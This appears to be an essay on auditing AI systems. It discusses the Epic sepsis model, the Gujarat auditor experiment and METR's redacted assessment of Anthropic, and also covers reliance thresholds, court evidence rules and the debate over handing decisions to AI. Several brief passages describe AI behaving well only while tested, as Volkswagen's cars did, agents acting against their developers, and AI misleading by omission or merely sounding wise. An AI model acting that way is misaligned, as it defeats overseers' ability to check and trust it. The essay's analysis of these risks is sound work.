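What auditors can find out depends on their access. An auditor who can only send the system questions can still measure its accuracy. One with access to the model's internals can use probes and similar tools. Training records can reveal that the model had already seen the test questions, and employees can explain an odd number in a spreadsheet. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. That seems right for hidden flaws and for claims about the company,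 but a study of how often a system misses blood clots needs scans more than source code. Deeper access also makes the auditor more dependent on the company, which can usually withdraw that access.

The auditor should choose the test cases, keep them secret beforehand and confirm that customers use the version under test. Otherwise a system might perform well only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly while it lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The next year they reported that the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

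Finally, a published audit is weaker evidence if the developer could have withheld an unfavourable one. In the earlier invented example, 95% of reliable systems and 20% of unreliable ones pass the test, so a pass raises the probability of reliability from 30% to 67%. If a developer can commission three such audits, which err independently, and publish only a favourable one, 49% of unreliable systems will have a pass to show, and a published pass raises the probability only to 47%. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer could have suppressed or edited the report.

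### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. By Epic's own figures, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

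In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Their figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total.

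Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. But a hospital buying an alarm cares about the patients its doctors would call septic, and Epic's figures were a poor guide to how well the model identified them. Wong and colleagues could find this out without seeing how the model worked, because the hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes.

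A 2024 follow-up by Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the same university suggested an explanation. The model's performance fell from 62% to about the level of guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Doctors who suspect an infection order tests and antibiotics, so a model that uses those orders as inputs can appear to predict what the doctors already think. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so these results apply to an old version.

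A newer study is closer to the man's situation. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in no more than about a third of cases, and did no better than the control group at choosing where to go. The people using models often left out important details, and sometimes overlooked a correct suggestion in the reply.

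Current models are much better than those three, and may ask for the missing details. But a developer could have truthfully advertised 95% accuracy for those systems, and the man would have learned very little from the figure. An auditor has to test the system together with the people who will use it, as Wong and colleagues did when they tested the sepsis alarm on a hospital's ordinary patients.

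### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Wong and colleagues worked for a university that used Epic's product, so they didn't need Epic's business. Commercial auditors usually work for the company they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain industrial plants to have an annual pollution audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

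Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for new rules, which applied for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

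Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

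Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to take a reading, so the false reports were mainly due to dishonesty rather than incompetence. The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the pay and the repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Someone who wants the same improvement would be safest copying all three changes.

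The comparison with AI is imperfect because auditors of an AI company often have no agreed measurement to repeat, which makes a biased judgement harder to detect. With a chimney, a second engineer can climb up and take the same reading, and everyone agrees on what the number should be.

### METR at Anthropic

In the most ambitious recent audit of a company's claims, METR spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data, so Anthropic's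 models probably helped process the evidence about the company.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access included scores for unreleased models and was broader than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, so the investigators relied on Anthropic's own records and staff. An auditor in that position can find inconsistencies but would struggle to detect a careful deception. There is no sign of one here, and some of the records were unflattering to the company.

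Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One of its main measurements was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

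METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but called the estimate subjective. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, which is reasonable because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run.

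These numbers are stronger evidence that progress has accelerated than for the figure of two. Outside readers can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it could not describe.

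Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. But companies have a stronger reason to protect the pace of their research, because it is a more valuable secret.

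### Where METR and Anthropic differed

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they might automate research. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors much the same. METR could also read the private version, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

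The public wording, "less than two", was literally true, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the wording was true would have passed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it disagrees about whether those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which it considers plausible. The disagreement matters because a company that sets its own threshold also decides when it has reached it, unless outsiders can see the figures.

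METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. That argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company changed in response.

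An auditor who wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published these criticisms, so they are fairly good evidence of independence. METR's agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence, because such an auditor would have agreed too. METR could also be biased in the other direction, since it depends on donations, and donors to a group that studies dangerous AI may find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones.

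An auditor can depend on the company it audits for more than money. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can discount its findings if they think they should.

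### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, publicly acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

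This argument has merit, and more so for the pace of research than for most subjects. Publicly describing a technique that makes AI research much faster would speed up the progress that worries METR. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous rather than just valuable.

Sharing the unredacted report confidentially with another body would avoid the choice between publishing everything and trusting METR. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* on December 4, saying that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee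 the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. White had explained why Anthropic won't publish the material but gave no separate reason for withholding it from a committee that promised confidentiality. Leaks are one possible reason. The committee would also need its own experts, since members of parliament are novices on the subject. Even so, a second group of readers with different interests could at least confirm that the hidden evidence exists and roughly supports METR's interpretation.

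### What rules require

METR was at Anthropic by agreement, and companies can refuse such agreements. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

American state laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law as passed does not require them to hire any. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure.

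SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. It also faces fines for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The redaction rule covers only developers' own documents, but a contract with an outside evaluator could easily apply the same terms to the evaluator's report.

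President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from the 90 days in an earlier draft. Participation is voluntary, and by September the government had still not published the framework for these reviews. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. A government review under unpublished rules may protect the public, but users can't know what a model has passed. A draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

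In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, several large AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a November article in Fortune, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from strict standards for auditors. But the accord is public, so anyone can check her objection without relying on her credibility.

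For now, companies set their own standards for evaluators' independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Accenture's evaluation may still be sound, but a shared definition of independence would have to address relationships like this one.

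The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers who searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. A public body could therefore choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment.

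European rules for medical devices are closer to Gujarat's old system. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer chooses an approved inspection body and pays its fees. Public authorities supervise these bodies, which is a real safeguard, but a manufacturer can still avoid one with a reputation for being difficult. A general chatbot may not need this inspection, because the rules apply to products that their makers intend for medical use. The man with the swollen calf could therefore be using a chatbot that nobody was required to test on cases like his.

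### Who audits the auditors?

Someone who needs an auditor because he can't judge a chatbot may also need someone to judge the auditor, and so on. This regress would be hopeless if each check were as difficult as the one before, but in Gujarat an auditor had to inspect a whole plant, while the engineer who came afterwards only had to repeat a few readings. Suppose an auditor falsifies 20 readings and engineers repeat a random tenth of all readings. The chance that they miss all 20 is about 12% (0.9²⁰), so even light checking makes regular cheating risky.

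Such checks have to be unpredictable. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud in 2001, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Former staff of that board later leaked its confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest auditing firms, which used them to revise its paperwork on the audits it knew the board would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The regulators learned of the leak from KPMG, after a partner raised it inside the firm in early 2017.

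Cotra proposes that auditors publish their evidence and methods so that others can check their work. Readers would still have to trust auditors not to lie about what they had seen, but could judge for themselves what it meant. Companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly auditor. She thinks METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face came close to this standard, although METR didn't publish its prompts or code. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came six weeks after her essay, fell well short because of the redactions. Readers can use published methods to spot a poor auditor only if the company lets the auditor publish enough.

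Replication works best where outsiders can gather their own data. Any hospital with Epic's model could repeat Wong and colleagues' study on its own patients, without asking Epic or Michigan for anything. A second team could repeat METR's assessment only with Anthropic's permission, and if it worked from the same internal records, it would inherit any mistakes in them. It might still catch errors in METR's analysis, and the wide range of results from different methods suggests that a second analysis would be worth doing.

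Assigning auditors at random has the best experimental support, but it requires a public body with the power to impose it and enough qualified auditors to choose from. Pollution auditing was an established trade in Gujarat, but few organisations can yet assess the pace of research inside an AI company, and choosing at random from a few mostly unqualified firms would not help. Changing how auditors are paid is easier. Governments could charge developers a levy and pay auditors from it, so that no auditor's income depended on a particular company's approval.

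Liability gives auditors a limited reason to be careful. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The scandal destroyed Andersen, but the risk of such a loss had not made it stop the fraud. Liability also depends on someone being able to show later that the auditor was wrong. That is feasible when a chatbot misses clots that scans then reveal. It is harder when an auditor has judged the risk of catastrophe to be "low", because years without a catastrophe prove little, and after one there may be no one left to sue. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also make claims too narrow to be useful.

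Competition between auditors can make audits less reliable if the audited company chooses the auditor. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, a third large agency, took business from the other two, their ratings rose and predicted defaults less well. The incentive reverses when the people who rely on the audit choose the auditor. A group of hospitals deciding which chatbot to offer patients would want the auditor who finds the most missed clots.

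Those hospitals would not have to trust that auditor for long either, because they could compare the chatbot's advice with scans of their own patients and would soon notice a large disagreement with the auditor's figures. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can yet check in a similar way the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the company's acceleration.

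## How much reliance is justified when checks are partial or missing?

People often have to act on an AI's assessment before anyone has checked it properly. They may know only that the chatbot did well on similar questions, or that an auditor approved last year's version. Whether that is enough depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that acting on a correct assessment leaves someone better off by B than ignoring it would, while acting on a wrong one leaves him worse off by L. If the assessment has a probability p of being correct, acting on it gains him pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only if

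p > L / (B + L)

When a chatbot predicts which of two trains will arrive ten minutes sooner, a wrong answer loses about as much time as a right one saves, so relying on the prediction is justified if its probability of being right is above 50%. If the loss from a wrong answer is nine times the gain from a right one, that probability must be above 90%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it must be above 99%.

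For the man with the swollen calf, acting on the diagnosis means staying at home. If he has only a strain, he saves an afternoon at the hospital, but if he has a clot, he could die. Even if he counted a missed clot as no worse than 99 wasted afternoons, he should stay at home only if the chance of a clot is below 1%. In the earlier example of three chatbots, the best one gave each of its 80 low-risk patients a 10% chance of a clot. That figure was accurate for the group, but it is above 1%, so all 80 should have had scans. A hospital could still use the chatbot's ratings to decide whom to scan first.

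High confidence thresholds are also the hardest to reach. To be 99% confident in an answer, a user needs to know that the system has handled about 300 cases like their own without a mistake.

### Paying for a check, or starting small

A shopkeeper asks an AI whether she can claim a certain tax deduction, and it answers yes. The deduction would save her $1,000, but claiming it wrongly would cost her $9,000 in penalties and fees, so claiming it without checking is worthwhile only if she is more than 90% sure that the AI is right. She is 95% sure, so claiming without checking would gain her $500 on average (0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $9,000). An accountant who always gets such questions right charges $200. If she asks him first and claims only with his approval, she gains $750 on average (0.95 × $1,000 − $200). She should therefore ask him, even though she is confident enough in the AI to claim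 without him. His fee is worth paying as long as her confidence in the AI is between 20% and about 98%.

A check that never rejects a right answer but catches only a share d of the wrong ones is worth up to d(1 − p)L to someone who would otherwise act. To the shopkeeper, the accountant's check is worth up to $450. A second chatbot that would catch 30% of the first one's errors is worth up to $135, and one that would repeat them all is worth nothing.

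A small trial can be better still. Suppose an AI recommends new prices to the manager of 100 shops, and the change would gain $1,000 per shop if the AI is right and lose $9,000 per shop if it is wrong. The manager is 60% sure the AI is right, so changing all the prices at once would lose $300,000 on average. If she tries the new prices in one shop and extends them only if they work, a mistake costs $9,000 instead of $900,000, and she gains $56,400 on average. The trial is worth running if she is more than about 8% sure the AI is right.

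This assumes that one shop is enough to show whether the prices work, and that she can change them back. The man with the swollen calf can't test a few days' rest this way, because a clot might travel to his lungs before he noticed anything was wrong.

### Is this asking more of AI than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Like Peters, Zerilli and colleagues pointed out that human minds are opaque too. They concluded that automated decisions should come with the kind of reasons people give one another, and that regulators who demand a full account of a system's inner workings are asking for something no human expert provides.

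The usual reply is that people's trust in doctors rests on more than the reasons doctors give. Like the surgeon in Konrad and colleagues' comparison, a doctor has passed examinations and worked under supervision. Patients can also sue her, and she can lose her licence. These checks apply whether or not she is honest about her own ability, so they give patients evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

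The reply only partly succeeds. Examinations do tell patients more about a doctor than about a chatbot, because exam writers could assume that a person who answers a few hundred medical questions well can do much of the rest of the job. Supervision is also valuable, but a hospital could supervise an AI system too, by comparing its diagnoses with later scans. Liability catches fewer mistakes than people imagine. In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues matched New York hospital records with malpractice claims and found that only 8 of the 280 patients whom reviewers judged victims of negligence had filed a claim. Many human experts face none of these checks. Anyone can set up as a management consultant, for example, so the reply gives a company no reason to prefer a consultant's strategy to a chatbot's.

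The reliance threshold is the same whether a person or an AI system makes the assessment. Licences and lawsuits matter because they can make a doctor more likely to be right, and a good trial can do as much for an AI system. If a chatbot missed fewer clots than doctors in a fair comparison on ordinary patients, patients would have more reason to rely on the chatbot. Refusing to use it until someone could explain every diagnosis would then be the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues describe. The chatbot should also be compared with the help a person can actually get, which for someone three days' travel from a clinic is only his own judgement.

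One good reason to be stricter with AI than with a doctor is that a widely used model has the same blind spot in every conversation. Other models often share it, so a second opinion may not help. A doctor's blind spot harms only her own patients, and the next doctor they see may notice the mistake. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system for millions of people should therefore ask for more evidence than a patient needs when choosing a doctor.

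### Courts and the expert's say-so

Jurors are novices who have to weigh expert opinions on matters they cannot check, so American courts have had to decide how much an expert's word is worth. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia who had smoked, developed lung cancer and sued General Electric and other companies. He blamed chemicals called PCBs, which had contaminated the fluid in the electrical transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. In 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions. It held that judges need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert". (*Ipse dixit* is Latin for "he himself said it".)

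Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires whoever calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers experts who use AI, but it may not cover an AI's conclusion if someone else presents it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a summary of an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty.

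The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. The proposal applied the tests in Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, described the response in its May 2026 report (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating". A system's assurance that its own output is reliable would be the same kind of say-so that the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject in Joiner's case.

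The committee then redrafted the rule to cover only AI. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A draft note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can access it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by presenting validation studies or other evidence of a low error rate. That seems a fair answer to Zerilli and colleagues, since a system nobody can explain could still qualify on its measured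 performance.

Lawyers can cross-examine a human expert but not a machine. The note therefore recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

None of this is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment, and planned to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it also declined to act in June and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. LCJ, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, mentions in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory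 Committee* a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary.

Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. A witness generally can't testify about what another person told her, and he proposes treating what an AI "told" her the same way, with exceptions for AI statements that courts should admit. Furman's committee thought hearsay was the wrong model because the law's remedy for it is to cross-examine the person who made the statement. That is a fair objection to using the hearsay rule to judge a tested system, but it is much weaker in the police officer's case, where the court only has to exclude the statement.

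Judges admit evidence that is more likely than not reliable because jurors will weigh it again. Jurors in a criminal trial need a much higher probability of guilt before they convict. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which puts the threshold for conviction at about 91%. An AI system that matches faces correctly 80% of the time might give the police a useful lead, but its match could not justify a conviction by itself.

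### Questions without an answer key

People can at least test an AI system used in court or in medicine on cases with known answers, but they have no such cases for the question of how much risk a government should accept on behalf of people who haven't been born. Nor can anyone score a strategy for the next century within the lifetimes of the people who wrote it.

Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, suggests a way to extend trust in AI to questions without known answers. Researchers can try many ways of getting good answers from AI on questions whose answers they know but the AI does not, then apply the methods that work to questions whose answers nobody knows. This is easier with AI than with people, because researchers can control what a model has already seen.

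Finnveden borrows an example from Tom Davidson in which an AI is trained to spot arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Researchers could test it on arguments about history or physics and then use it on an essay about ethics. If an argument would be just as convincing for a false conclusion as for a true one, its persuasiveness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so readers can ignore how convincing it feels.

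A system that does well on questions people can check may not do well on questions they can't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is poor at everything, a 30% chance that it is good at everything, and a 20% chance that it is good only at questions people can check. A long run of correct answers practically rules out the first possibility, and so raises the chance that the system is good at everything from 30% to 60%. More correct answers can't raise it above 60%, because a system that is good only at checkable questions would have the same record.

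A system could quite plausibly be reliable only where people can check its answers. Developers can reward a model for being right on questions they can check, but on other questions they may have little to reward except answers that people like. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would pass every test that people can mark.

Researchers could learn more by testing whether methods carry over between fields where they can check the answers. If a method chosen for its success in economics also worked in medicine and then in military history, it would be less surprising if it worked in ethics too. This would still be indirect evidence, because in each of the first three fields someone could have corrected the model during training.

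Another obstacle is that a reputation can take a long time to build. Finnveden acknowledges this and treats it as a reason to start early. Models get replaced, but an organisation that uses them could keep its methods public and build its own record. His example is GiveWell, which recommends charities. Many people trust it because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check parts of it.

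Finnveden also thinks people may find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side of a controversy it will favour. Once an AI has given its verdict on the minimum wage, for example, those who dislike the verdict have a motive to call the method unreliable. He is probably right about the motive, but people who commit to a method in advance give up one of their few checks, because a sufficiently absurd verdict can be good evidence that the method has failed.

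### Wei Dai on philosophical questions

Philosophical judgements are harder to check than long-range forecasts, because people disagree about what would count as a good answer. A forecast for 2100 will at least turn out to be right or wrong. In a 2020 survey, English-speaking philosophers split into roughly equal thirds among the three leading approaches to ethics, so anyone marking an AI's ethical judgements against expert opinion would first have to choose which group's views to use.

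In 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai described philosophy as a debate that apparently never ends. Mathematicians can settle a question by checking a proof, but a philosophical argument may look sound until somebody thinks of a new objection, and nobody knows how to tell when no objections are left.

In 2024 he compared the problem to the hands in AI-generated pictures. Image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers, and anyone could see the mistake. He feared that most people won't notice if future AI systems reason badly about philosophy. Developers who train on people's approval could then produce systems that are very good at sounding wise.

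Finnveden shares part of this worry. He has opinions about which ways of deliberating on ethics to trust, but he doubts that someone who had already deliberated badly would agree. Such a person might reject good advice from an AI because it conflicted with their own mistakes.

The worry is strongest for positive answers. People can often recognise a refutation in philosophy. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the view, once held by many philosophers, that knowledge is justified true belief. In a case with the same structure, someone glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. He has a justified true belief about the time, but most people agree that he doesn't know it. Readers could judge Gettier's cases without trusting him, but more than sixty years later, philosophers have not agreed on a replacement definition. If an AI found a counterexample like Gettier's,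 people could check it, but they couldn't check an AI's claim to have found the correct definition.

Finnveden also suggests using AI to describe how people with different outlooks would respond to an argument. Those people can then judge whether the AI has represented them fairly. A Catholic and a utilitarian could each confirm that an AI understands their views on euthanasia, even though neither could confirm the AI's own verdict.

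### Breaking a judgement into parts

When nobody can check a conclusion, people may still be able to check most of what supports it. Finnveden's ideal is a justification in which people can check each step separately, and the conclusion follows if every step passes. A Lean proof achieves this, but he thinks it may be infeasible for other kinds of answer.

A city could ask an AI whether to spend $500 million on a sea wall that would prevent $10 billion of damage 100 years from now. Engineers can check the cost of the wall, and climate scientists can examine the damage forecast. But the answer also depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting. At 1% a year, the $10 billion counts as about $3.7 billion today, well above the cost of the wall, but at 5% it counts as only about $76 million. Disagreement about the rate is partly ethical, because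 it concerns how much the interests of future people should count. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about climate policy in the 2000s largely because they used different rates.

An AI that simply recommended the wall would have settled this ethical question for the city, perhaps without mentioning it. A more useful reply would be that the wall is worth building at any discount rate below about 3%. The council could check that figure with a calculator and then debate which rate to use.

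Separate checks have other limits. If an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 82%. And a person who checks every step won't find a consideration that the AI left out, such as the possibility that most residents will have moved inland by then. An AI could mislead the council this way without making a false statement.

Often nobody can give a single probability that such advice is right. Someone who thinks it is between 60% and 95% should act on the advice if the loss from a mistake would be less than 1.5 times the gain from being right, and should not if the loss would be more than 19 times the gain. Between those limits, the decision depends on how cautious they want to be. Acting on the advice is more likely to be justified when the choice is reversible, since reversing it can limit the harm from a mistake.

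### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Giving an AI lasting authority over people would be among the hardest choices to reverse. On November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus on this question. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, they think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

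Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

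Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

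Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture at Harvard that the AI industry silently accepts a future in which AI sidelines humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agree that it is good. OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

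Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought greater autonomy was clearly desirable in many of these cases, but that it might make sense to limit AI's freedom to develop more powerful AI.

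He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

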